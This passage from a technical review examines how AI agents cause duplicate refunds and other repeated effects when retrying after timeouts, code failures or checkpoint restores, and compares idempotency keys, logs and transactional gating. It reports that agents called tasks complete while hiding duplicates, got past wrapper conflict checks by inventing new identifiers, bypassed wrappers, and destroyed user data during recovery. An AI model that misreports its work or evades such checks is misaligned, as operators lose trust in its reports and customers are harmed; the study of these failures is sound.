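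Capability helped, but not evenly. When the tasks also contained other hazards, such as messages from people trying to change the agent's instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled the error in 10.7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 12.9%. Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 83% of the same tasks when they contained no hazards, mishandled it in 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol mishandled it in 48.9%, although in Li's experiment it created duplicates in only 1% of the episodes where a read-back could have settled the question. The two experiments used different measures and tasks, but a shop still can't assume that a model which checks carefully in one setting will do so in another. Models also seem more likely to retry without checking after a code 500 than after a timeout.

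### Why checking cannot guarantee a single refund

Even a model that checked every time would sometimes pay twice. Li's Proposition 1 applies to a write that isn't idempotent and takes no key. Take any recovery policy that depends only on what the agent can observe, and suppose that it always completes the task when the original request has vanished. That policy will create a duplicate if the original request is slow enough. For the lamp refund, the proof runs as follows:

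1. Imagine two versions of events. In both, the $40 request times out at 14:00:10 and the refund list is empty. In one version the request has vanished. In the other it sits in a queue and will run after a delay δ.
2. Suppose that when the request has vanished, the policy always gets the customer her money within a time T of the timeout, say ten minutes. Only a new request can do that, so the harness sends one by 14:10:10.
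3. Let λ be the lag before a payment shows in the refund list, say one minute, and choose a delay δ > T + λ. Twelve minutes is enough. The list then looks the same in both versions until after 14:10:10.
4. The policy depends only on observations, and these are identical up to the moment of the new request. So the harness sends the new request in the slow version as well, and the service pays $40.
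5. At 14:12:10 the original request leaves the queue, and the service pays another $40.

A policy that waits longer has a larger T, but the delay can exceed any T. Checking more often doesn't help, because each check returns the same empty list. A more capable model doesn't help either, because the information that would distinguish the two versions has not reached the agent.

The proof still allows some ways to avoid a duplicate without a key. A policy of never resending the refund works, but it leaves the customer unpaid if the original request was lost. Someone with access to the payment company's queue can check it for the missing request. And if the company guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than a limit Δ after the timeout, the harness can wait for Δ + λ and then check once. A refund that is still missing then will never arrive, so a retry is safe. An idempotency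 key makes these measures unnecessary because the late original and the retry count as one request.

Liu and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry = ProtectedReplay ∨ ∀w ∈ W: [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here W is the set of states of the world consistent with the agent's observations and the tool's contract. The rule permits a retry if a valid key protects it, or if the original request has ended without effect in every state in W. A retry that breaks this rule can turn out well only by luck. An empty refund list from an ordinary query does not meet the second condition, because W still contains states in which the request is running or the list is out of date.

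Models do not follow this rule consistently. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a software task had timed out and a lookup had returned "not found". Without an idempotency key, the model had to choose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved. When the evidence was labelled "weak", GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 38 of 48 decisions (79%) if "retry" was the first option listed, and in 139 of 144 (97%) if it was listed later. Liu and colleagues do not count these choices as errors, because the prompt did not explain that a lookup can be out of date, but the order of the options should not affect the decision because it has no bearing on whether a retry is safe.

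Liu and colleagues note that a model can hold back once and still write again later in the same episode. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 of its decisions, but in Li's longer episodes, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late commits. The two tests used different tasks and settings.

### How well does waiting work?

The value of waiting out the longest possible delay depends on how long that delay is and whether anyone knows it. Li tested this with a harness that intercepted each retry, waited for an assumed limit plus any documented lag, and then checked. Li tested four models on late commits, with either a fixed delay of 90 seconds or the range of 40 seconds to two hours described in the previous section. The table gives the share of episodes in which every effect happened exactly once, and the average simulated length of an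 episode.

| Policy | Fixed delay: success | Fixed delay: minutes | Varying delay: success | Varying delay: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Assume a 60-second limit | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Assume a 120-second limit | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Assume a five-minute limit | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Assume a one-hour limit | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
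| Keys accepted on every write and attached by the harness | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With the fixed delay, success rises from 43% to 99% once the assumed limit exceeds the true 90 seconds. The delay adds less than a minute per episode compared with leaving the agent alone. It also works better than keys, because agents sometimes change a key and make it ineffective. So where a service documents a short limit and keeps to it, waiting is a quick and effective remedy.

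The varying delays are harder to handle. Waiting an hour was long enough for 82% of the delays in the simulation, and in the other 18% any retry produced a duplicate. The success rate is slightly higher than 82% because some agents never retried. A customer might not mind waiting an extra hour for her $40, but an agent in the middle of a deployment can't pause for an hour after every timeout. Li also tried an idealised harness that could detect requests still in progress and waited exactly as long as each one needed. It reached a 99% success rate with an average wait of 19.5 minutes, which is about the best that waiting can achieve under these delays.

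Li chose the distribution of these delays, so the 84% is not a forecast for any real service. With real services, too, checking before a retry depends on a known limit to the delay. Li says few services document one, and none of the simulated tools did. A shop that sets its own waiting time from past experience is safe only until a request takes longer than any it has seen.

### A key on every write

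To measure the contract's own effect, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and described the new argument to the agents. The models, tasks and faults stayed the same. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, although the prompt didn't tell them to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for the four models in this experiment, and redelivery duplicates fell from 74% to 7%.

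No improvement on the agent's side helped nearly as much as having every write accept an idempotency key. When most writes took no key, an idealised harness that could see requests in progress reached only 87% exactly-once success across all the faults. Nearly all its remaining failures were redeliveries, which happen after the request has left the harness. When every write accepted a key and the harness attached one, success reached 99%. Li also designed this comparison after the preregistration, but the effect is large and its mechanism simple, which makes it more convincing than most late additions.

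The choice of harness made little difference. With the original contracts, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI had duplicates in 27% to 30% of episodes, compared with 26% for a minimal harness running the same models. When every write accepted an idempotency key, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four harnesses.

The fault-injection trials in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fit the same pattern. With lost and delayed replies, the paper reports repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials for each of three simpler recovery schemes, and in none for a fourth, more elaborate one. All the repeats came from two of the three operations in the test. The service behind the third checks the current state before it makes a change, so it refused every second request, whichever scheme had sent it.

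### Precautions that backfired

Some ordinary precautions did harm in Li's experiments. For example, automatic retries by the client software lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the client resends the request before the model can check whether the first one took effect.

A wrapper modelled on the one by Mansoor and colleagues did no such damage, but it barely helped. Its average success rate across four models was within about 0.2 points of the agents' success rate without it. Three of the four were frontier models that already checked before retrying, and none of the wrapper's checks could detect a request still in progress.

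Li's fuller version of the wrapper, called the guard, also attached keys where a service accepted them, checked again after the documented lag, and blocked repeats that it couldn't verify. It raised success for the weakest of the four models, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, from 59% to 76%, but it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates on late commits from 50% to 71%. After an uncertain write, the guard added a note to the conversation saying that it would verify before any identical retry. With that note, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and it checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. The guard's check couldn't detect requests in progress either, so the additional retries led to more duplicates. Li recommends that a harness attach keys silently, or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

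Models can also create more duplicates when they can read back a write than when they can't. Among faults in which the write took effect, frontier models duplicated 31% of writes when the list lagged behind, 28% when it was up to date, and 13% when they had no way to check. They asked the operator in 87% of the episodes where they couldn't check, but usually acted on the list when they had one, even if it did not yet show the write. This doesn't justify removing read-backs from a tool, because the advantage of having no list depends on a simulated operator who sees what really happened and always answers truthfully, and only one platform in the simulation lacked a list.

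The effect of the lag itself is clearer. When an acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending, 13.4% of episodes ended in a duplicate if the list was delayed, compared with 0.8% if it was up to date. When Li deleted the sentences about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched episodes. The description of a tool that lists refunds should therefore state how far behind the list can be.

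The agents showed no sign of being more careful when a write couldn't be undone. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible writes in 6.3%. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that they were less careful with irreversible writes.

The agents' reports seldom revealed the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. Automatic grading can miss the same errors. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that the researchers behind a system called Rubicon found in 30 live runs that reports of completion hid duplicated effects, and that the scorer of τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, accepted a duplicated refund.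 A shop that relies on its agent's closing message would therefore miss most double refunds. To catch them, it has to compare the refunds on each charge with the ones it meant to make.

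## Who should create the key?

An idempotency key works only if every attempt at the same action carries the same key. According to Liu and colleagues, the duplicates in Li's analysis of late-commit retries involved keys that agents had changed or left out. The risk of such errors depends on which part of the system creates the key and what information it uses.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), by Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov, distinguishes a logical operation, such as refunding one broken lamp, from the attempts to carry it out. A retry is a second attempt at the same logical operation. If ℓ(a) is the logical operation that attempt a belongs to, a good key satisfies

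key(a) = key(b) if and only if ℓ(a) = ℓ(b).

A key can break this rule in two ways. The shop pays twice if two attempts at one refund carry different keys. If two separate refunds carry the same key, the payment service treats the second as a repeat, and the customer never gets it. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that the second error is silent.

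### Two $40 refunds under four kinds of key

Suppose the agent requests the refund for the broken lamp at 14:00:00. The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost, and at 14:00:12 the model writes the call again. At 14:04:00 the customer reports that a second lamp is cracked, and the model requests another $40 on the same charge. The service has received three requests for two intended refunds, and the customer should end up with $80.

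**The model generates the key.** If the tool has a key argument, the model can fill it in. The result is correct if the model reuses its first key for the retry and writes a new one for the second lamp. If it writes a new random key for every call, the customer gets a third payment, for a total of $120. If it writes a descriptive key such as `refund-order-1042` and reuses it for the second lamp, the customer gets only $40.

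**Software hashes the arguments.** A hash function turns text into a short string, and the same text always produces the same string. A hash of the charge and the amount gives a retry the same key as the first attempt, but it also gives that key to the second lamp's refund. Because the arguments match, the service's fingerprint check finds no conflict, and the service returns the saved reply for the first refund instead of issuing a second. The model then wrongly tells the customer that another $40 is on its way.

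Hashing more of the request doesn't reliably fix this. AWS recommends a hash of the workflow's ID, the type of task and the body of the request. The workflow ID separates refunds in different workflows, but both lamp refunds may belong to the same workflow. If the body includes a reason for the refund that the model writes, rewording it in a retry produces a new key and a duplicate payment. If the model gives the same reason for the second lamp, the keys match and the shop doesn't pay a refund it owes.

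**Software adds a time window to the hash.** Mansoor and colleagues use the formula

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket),

where the payload is the call's arguments and the timestamp bucket identifies the interval in which the call falls, such as 14:00 to 14:10. The wrapper sends one key with all its own attempts at an operation. But when the model writes the call again, the wrapper may compute a new key, and the result then depends on whether both calls fall in the same interval.

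If the intervals have length w and the first call falls at a random point in one of them, a retry after a delay d gets a new key with probability d/w. A second refund after a gap g gets the first refund's key with probability 1 − g/w. Both formulas assume that d and g are shorter than w. For the lamp refunds, d is 12 seconds and g is four minutes:

| Length of interval | Retry gets a new key | Second refund gets the first one's key |
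|---|---|---|
| One minute | 20% | 0% |
| Ten minutes | 2% | 60% |
| One hour | 0.3% | 93% |

A longer interval prevents more duplicates but blocks more legitimate refunds. An interval long enough to cover a harness that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday would last several days, so the shop could rarely pay the same customer two equal refunds in one week.

Pan and Hou describe a production system that computes the key from selected arguments and returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours of the first call. The operator can change the 24-hour default. If the selected arguments were the charge and the amount, this rule would catch every same-day retry of a lamp refund, but it would also block the refund for the second lamp.

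**The harness assigns an identifier to each intended action.** The harness creates K1 for the first lamp's refund and K2 for the second, saves both, and attaches K1 to every attempt at the first refund. This satisfies the rule, provided the harness can match each new call from the model to the right refund.

| Source of the key | Retry at 14:00:12 | Second refund at 14:04:00 | Customer receives |
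|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with a new key for every call | Pays again | Pays | $120 |
| Hash of charge and amount | Pays nothing | Wrongly pays nothing | $40 |
| Same hash with ten-minute intervals | Pays nothing in 98% of cases | Wrongly pays nothing in about 60% of cases | $40 or $80 |
| Harness, with one identifier per intended refund | Pays nothing | Pays | $80 |

### Can a model pick the right key?

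By the time the customer reports the second lamp, the conversation may contain more than one key, and a model that retries has to choose among them. Liu and colleagues tested this choice with four timed-out software tasks like the one in their option-order experiment. This time the prompt included the original request's key, an explanation of how the service handles keys, and a warning that a lookup can be out of date.

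Some versions of the prompt added one line with a second key that was not valid for the request. Only the description of that key varied. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version:

| Description of the second key | Reused the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
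| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions with every version.

Other descriptions containing the words "recovery key" also affected Luna. With three of these, such as "Possible recovery key", it reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions, compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral descriptions, such as "Another key string". Liu and colleagues suggest that the words "recovery key" may lead the model to use the key. The keys' names also mattered. When the prompt called the second key unrelated, Luna reused the valid key in 7 of 20 decisions if it was named "key-A" and in 15 of 20 if it was named "key-B".

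The second key was a stress test, so these figures do not show how often an agent would meet a misleading key in real use. Liu and colleagues also chose the phrases themselves, turned off the models' reasoning and tested one decision at a time. But another operation's key could easily appear in a tool's log or in an example that the agent retrieves. If the harness attaches the key, the model does not have to choose one, so its sensitivity to labels cannot affect which key is used.

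### What agents do after their own code fails

The experiments so far injected faults, but in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally in code written by agents. Many agents write a block of code that makes several tool calls. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, and they are repeated when the agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again. A mistake in the code is enough to cause this, even if the network works. For example, a block might refund the $40 and then crash because of a misspelt field name in the line that updates the order. The corrected block would refund the $40 again.

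The data came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated, database-backed apps. In 13,988 recorded runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the line that failed. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued those writes again. Some repeats are harmless or even necessary, so this figure alone does not measure damage.

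To measure it, they built a list of 1,917 candidate episodes with an improved detector and drew 200 at random, 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 or 2026. They replayed each episode and saved the databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. In 145 episodes, the first two snapshots showed that the block had changed something before it failed. Two language models then independently judged whether the agent's later actions had caused changes that the task did not allow, and they agreed in 169 of the 200 episodes. The researchers used the database to settle disagreements. One researcher also labelled 60 of the agreed episodes without seeing the models' labels and reached the same result in 59.

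Of the 145 confirmed episodes, 143 had a clear outcome. In 30 of these, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for the sizes of the two groups, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial executions lead to a harmful recovery, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. In four, the agent destroyed data that had existed before the failed block, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering a product the task did not ask for. A rule that searched for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the whole sample but only 41% of all the harm, because a wrong order or deletion may not repeat an earlier call.

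The 24.6% rate is a poor forecast for current agents. Only nine of the 200 episodes came from 2026 models, and 136 of the 145 confirmed ones involved the shopping app. The rate was 29.5% for the older models and 14.6% for the newer ones, but one setup of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied 86 of the 100 newer episodes, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress between model generations. Some of the wrong orders could also be ordinary planning mistakes that would have happened without the failure. The sample does show that agents can repeat completed writes without any lost reply or crash, so keys have to survive a rewrite of the agent's code.

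#### Identifiers from the model

Trofimov and Novikov then ran a small pilot to test whether the model could supply the keys. They selected 17 of the confirmed episodes, ten with a harmful recovery and seven in which a repeat was legitimate. They replayed each one up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b continue. The model had to send its calls through a wrapper and give each operation an identifier, which the wrapper treated as an idempotency key.

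| Condition | Episodes | Episodes with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| Model supplies identifiers, and the wrapper only observes | 17 | 6 |
| Wrapper enforces the identifiers | 17 | 5 |
| Wrapper enforces them and the system rejects writes that bypass it | 17 | 7 |
| Researchers set the identifiers for calls in the failed block | 10 | 4 |

None of the conditions detectably reduced harm. When the wrapper enforced identifiers but the system still allowed direct writes, 503 of 823 write requests bypassed the wrapper. Rejecting direct writes ended the bypassing, but harm did not fall, because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers or made wrong changes that were not repeats. When the researchers set the identifiers in advance, the wrapper reported three conflicts on completed work, and each time the model got past the conflict by choosing a new identifier.

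The pilot covers one small model, one prompt and 17 selected episodes, and the conditions differ by one or two episodes, so it cannot show that keys from models never help. When every tool that made unsafe writes accepted keys, Li's agents attached them to nearly all of those writes, and duplicates fell sharply. But those agents mostly had to repeat a single call, whereas a model that has rewritten a whole block of code has to recognise which new lines correspond to operations it has already carried out.

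#### Keys from the arguments

For the other source, Trofimov and Novikov analyzed existing episodes instead of running new ones. They checked whether each of the 132 harmful writes in the 30 harmful recoveries would have matched an earlier successful call to the same function with the same arguments. They tried three definitions of "the same arguments". The strictest compared all arguments except login details. The second also ignored six options that do not change the target, such as one that clears the cart before adding a product. The loosest compared only the target object, quantities and amounts.

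| Kind of harm | Harmful recoveries | Every harmful write matched, strictest definition | Every harmful write matched, loosest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Destroyed data | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong change made for the first time | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 14 | 18 |

Keys based on arguments would therefore have caught most duplications, but not those where the model changed a detail. In one task, gpt-oss-20b created copies of the same address under new names, and only the loosest definition of a duplicate matched them. That definition ignores an address's name and street, so it would also treat two different addresses as the same if they differed only in those fields.

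The keys would also have matched 250 to 254 successful writes that the tasks required, all of which changed a shopping cart. These writes occurred in 30 of the confirmed episodes, 23 of which contained no harm. For instance, an agent might add a product, clear the cart and then need to add the same product again for the next order. If the service returned the saved reply for the second addition, the cart would stay empty, just as the lamp customer would not receive her second $40.

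The estimate of 14 to 18 recoveries is an upper limit, because Trofimov and Novikov assume that an agent would not change its arguments after the system refused a call. Some agents would, as the pilot's model did with its identifiers. A hash of the arguments suits actions that should happen only once with those arguments, such as closing a particular account, but it is unsafe for actions whose effects add up, such as partial refunds or additions to a cart.

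### When a restored agent asks again

Many harnesses save checkpoints so that long-running agents can continue after a crash. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent's state at one moment, including the conversation and the agent's position in the task. After a crash, the harness resumes from the last checkpoint, but this does not undo anything at the payment company. If the checkpoint dates from 13:59 and the refund went out at 14:00, the restored conversation contains no record of the refund.

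An ordinary program restored in this way can send exactly the same request again if its key was part of the saved state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails with language models. The restored model writes the request again, and the text can differ even at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most likely output, because rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic can change which word the model picks. If the model also generates a random reference for the payment, it generates a new one, and the bank treats the request as a new payment.

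They tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B. A simulated bank recognised duplicate payments by their reference. All ten trials ended with a duplicate when the harness restored a checkpoint from just before the payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. The comparison isolates the restore as the cause, but ten trials of each kind with one model don't establish a general rate.

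In a larger measurement, Rubicon (Trofimov and Novikov) found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, or 44%. It proposes letting the runtime, the software that runs the agent, own the identity of each action.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible tool call and checking the log after a restore. A small language model would compare the new call with the log, ignoring fields that normally change, such as request IDs and timestamps, and focusing on those that express intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the calls mean the same thing, the system would return the recorded reply without repeating the call. If they differ, it would block the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not yet built this system, and they note that the model could make mistakes when comparing calls.

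The two lamps would be a hard case for it. Suppose the agent had refunded only the first lamp before the crash, and the restored agent now requests both refunds. The log contains one $40 refund, and both new calls resemble it. The system would have to match the entry to one call and allow the other. If it matched the same entry twice, the customer would not receive her second refund.

#### What agent frameworks repeat

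The framework, the ready-made software on which developers build harnesses, also affects whether a restored agent repeats work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks. Most tests used fixed programs instead of a language model, to separate the frameworks' behaviour from the model's. Each program performed steps with a countable effect. Khan interrupted and resumed the program, then compared the number of effects with the framework's records.

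| Framework and version | What happened to completed work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ran again after a crash, but not after an ordinary pause for input |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Ran again after a restore |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Ran again if it came before a wait in the same step, but not if it was in an earlier step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Did not run again after a restore |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Did not run again, because the program could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

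The documentation is an unreliable guide to these differences. LlamaIndex's documentation tells developers to make the work before a wait safe to repeat, which matches what Khan measured. CrewAI's says that its checkpoints let a program resume "without re-running completed work", but in the test the first step ran twice. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the initial values, so its own counter matched a single run, and only the external count showed the duplicate. A shop that checked the framework's records after such a restore would see one refund when the payment company had made two.

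LangGraph also repeated a step whose result it had already saved. Khan stopped a two-step program after each of the five operations LangGraph uses to save its progress. Completed work ran again in all four cases where the program had not yet finished.

Duplicates can also arise without a crash, if two processes resume the same paused program at about the same time. This might happen if a message queue delivers the instruction to resume twice. In LangGraph, both processes carried out the waiting step in all ten trials. Khan repeated the test 400 times with two to 16 processes, and the step took effect 2,628 times instead of 400. In a corrected version, the first process claims the pause in shared storage before doing anything else, and the system refuses the others.

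These results apply to particular versions from July 2026, and Khan makes no claim about how often the faults occur in practice. Restoring an agent doesn't always cause a duplicate. In tests with OpenAI's Agents SDK, two real models each made a charge and then continued from a saved session 40 times, and neither repeated the charge.

A step can run twice without paying twice if both runs send the same key. But if the step generates a random key, the second run will generate a different one. For this reason, AWS warns against using random identifiers and timestamps created at the time of a retry. The harness therefore has to create and save the key before the step that uses it begins.

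### Tying a key to one intended action

A harness can easily keep the same key for its own retries, because it is resending the same call. A call that the model has written again is harder to classify. Harnesses usually give each tool call its own ID, but an earlier post on tianpan.co (2026) points out that a model which plans the same action again produces a call with a new ID. Using that ID as the idempotency key would turn every rewritten call into a new refund. The blog recommends that the orchestrator, the part of the harness that manages the task, derive a key that stays the same after replanning or a crash.

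One suggestion on the blog is to number the agent's decisions. This separates two intended refunds of the same amount, but the counter must not advance when the model repeats an old call. For the lamp refunds, the harness would have to recognise the call at 14:00:12 as part of decision 1 and the call at 14:04:00 as decision 2. It could treat a matching call as a retry while the first refund's outcome is uncertain. But that rule would delay or suppress the second lamp's refund if the customer reported that lamp before the first outcome was clear. It would also fail after a restore, because the log might list the first refund as complete when the model requests it again.

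A more reliable method is to link each refund to a record that exists before the model makes the call. The shop could open a numbered claim for each damaged lamp and require the claim number as an argument of `refund_payment`. The harness would compute the key from the order, the claim number and the word "refund". A retry for the first lamp would produce the same key even if the model reworded the reason or restarted from a checkpoint. The second lamp would get a different key because it has its own claim. An approval for one specific refund could also serve as the record.

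The model can still cite the wrong claim. If it uses the first lamp's claim for the second lamp, the service won't make a new payment. But the harness can check a claim number against the shop's database, which it can't do with a random string. The shop also has to prevent duplicate claims. If the agent opens the claims itself and repeats that call after a timeout, it can create two claims for one lamp, each with a valid key.

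Once the harness has identified the action, it needs to save the key before sending anything. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) describes a system that first commits a reservation, a permanent record of the action it is about to take. Every later request reuses the key and arguments from that record unchanged. If the model rewords its reason, the harness ignores the new version and sends the saved text. If the outcome is uncertain, the reservation stays in place, and the system retries only after an authoritative check confirms that the action did not happen. This is stricter than a working key requires.

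*Cordon* (2026) keeps the key in an outbox, much like the one Munjal suggests, so that it is still available after a crash.

The record also has to outlast whatever might fail. A key in the harness's memory protects retries within one run, but it disappears if the process crashes. A key stored only in the checkpoint can also be lost. If the harness created K1 after the last checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint removes K1 along with the model's memory of the refund. The shop should keep its keys in a separate database that restoring a checkpoint can't roll back.

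Even a stable key does not show how the first attempt ended. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* reports that uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain when the harness no longer checked with the service after a failure. In that case, the customer would have received at most one refund, but the agent could not have told her whether the money was on its way.

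## What can be done when a tool accepts no key?

A key is useless if the tool has no field for it. In the services Li simulated, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept a key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. Of the remaining remedies, the strongest is to change the request so that repeating it does no harm, and the weakest is to hand uncertain cases to a person.

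### Make repetition harmless

Suppose a customer has $100 of store credit in the shop's own database and spends $40 of it. If the agent's tool subtracts $40 and a retry runs it again, her balance falls to $20. If the tool instead uses an idempotent write, setting the balance to $60, it stays at $60 however many times the tool runs. In Li's experiment, frontier models produced no duplicates with idempotent writes.

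Setting a fixed value can still go wrong if the balance changes in the meantime. If a $25 gift card raises it from $60 to $85, a delayed copy of the request sets it back to $60 and wipes out the gift. A conditional write prevents this. Each row in the database carries a version number that rises with every change, and the request names the version that the agent read:

`UPDATE credit SET balance = 60, version = 8 WHERE customer = 311 AND version = 7`

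The first copy to arrive raises the version from 7 to 8. Later copies still require version 7, so they change nothing. This version check also works for late commits and redelivery, where a read-back fails.

If the first request succeeded but its reply was lost, the retry is refused because the agent's own earlier write changed the balance. If the model then reads the new balance and starts again, it will calculate 60 − 40 and set the balance to $20, deducting the same $40 twice. A safer condition is tied to the specific payment, such as "only if order 1042 has no credit payment yet", and the same database operation records that payment.

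The wording of the refusal matters too. In an experiment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), software blocked writes because something had changed that made any further attempt unsafe. It then gave the agents different explanations:

| What the agent received | Share of blocks after which it tried again |
|---|---|
| "Version changed", with data from a copy of the database | 48.2% |
| "Version changed", with the current data | 26.6% |
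| "Precondition failed", with the current data | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and the value found | 1.6% |

The software enforced the block in every case, so the explanations only changed how often agents tried to get past it. The last improvement was smaller than the five-point difference the study's protocol had specified.

Version checks also protect agents from one another. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages the side effects of agents' tool calls. In one simulation, four agents worked on the same retail order, some to cancel it and others to change its address. Without coordination, they made about five conflicting writes per run. With Atomix they made none in 100 runs, but when its version check was removed they made 4.87 per run. Atomix only counts changes that pass through it, so it would miss an employee's edit in another program.

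Conditional writes suit database rows, support tickets and other records whose current state the tool can compare with an expected value. They don't work for sending an email, which has no such state. They would work for the lamp refund only if the payment company offered an operation such as "bring the total refunded on this charge to $40".

### Record the intent before sending

Databases recover from crashes by logging a description of each change before making it, a technique called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) applies it to agents. A tool wrapper can likewise log "about to refund $40 for claim 17", send the request, and add the reply to the log when it arrives. If the model repeats the call, the wrapper finds the entry for claim 17 and sends nothing.

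*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this order and adds that handing the entry to the operating system is enough to preserve it if only the harness crashes. For the entry to survive a power cut, the harness has to force it onto the disk, which is slower.

The log leaves a gap, as the lamp refund shows:

| When the wrapper crashes | Log after the restart | Already paid | Total if it sends the request again | Total if it doesn't |
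|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing the entry | Empty | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| After the entry, before sending | "About to refund" | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| After the payment, before recording the reply | "About to refund" | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| After recording the reply | "Refunded" | $40 | $80 | $40 |

The wrapper can safely send the request if the log is empty, and must not send it if the last entry is "refunded". But if the last entry is "about to refund", the customer may or may not have received her $40. Better logging cannot remove this ambiguity, because an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations" (*L3M*, 2026).

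The wrapper therefore needs a rule for the uncertain entry. Mohammadi and colleagues stopped their prototype 50 times at each of four similar points. It never duplicated the effect, but the effect was missing after all 100 crashes that happened before it ran. These were unit tests with a single process and a local database, so they provide little evidence about a refund at another company.

*Nexus* (2026) also reports a test of the other choice. The researchers killed an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages, before the agent could record it. All 24 runs, spread over four recovery methods, eventually gave the right final output, but the service held 174 effects instead of the 144 expected from one effect per stage. In the runs that paused at the uncertain stage, no further effect occurred until someone intervened.

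*Agent libOS* (2026) adopts the cautious rule that a request's outcome stays unknown if the request may have been sent. An intent log works with any tool because it needs no support from the service. Without that support, however, it can't stop a message queue beyond the wrapper from delivering the refund request twice.

### Hold effects back until the step succeeds

Many duplicates begin with a step that fails halfway, such as the earlier code that refunded $40 and then crashed on a misspelt field name. If the harness puts the refund on a waiting list, the crash happens before any money moves. The harness then discards the list, the corrected code adds the refund again, and the harness sends it after the whole step succeeds. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* suggests this approach for such failures but doesn't test it.

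#### How Atomix holds effects

Atomix groups the calls that belong together into a transaction and treats their effects according to whether it can delay or undo them:

- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen at once. If the transaction fails, Atomix undoes them in reverse order.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as writes to local files, wait in a private area until the transaction succeeds.
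- **Irreversible effects**, such as emails and money transfers, wait at a gate. The model receives a reply that the action is queued.

When all the calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction, which means that it can add nothing more. Atomix then checks whether earlier work could still interfere. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that gives its place in a common sequence. Each resource r, such as an order, has a marker F(r), which the harness advances when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. The transaction may commit, or become final, only if

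F(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

If the version check also passes, Atomix opens the gate and the email goes out. The markers cover only work the harness tracks, so they don't show a refund request still waiting in the payment company's queue.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with emails that should never have gone out, because a tool had failed, for example, or the agent had chosen another plan. There were five such reasons, with 100 trials each:

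| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method still delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older techniques also let no unwanted email through. One of them requires each tool to reserve an effect first and confirm or cancel it later. The two techniques needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix, so Atomix's advantage over them here is convenience.

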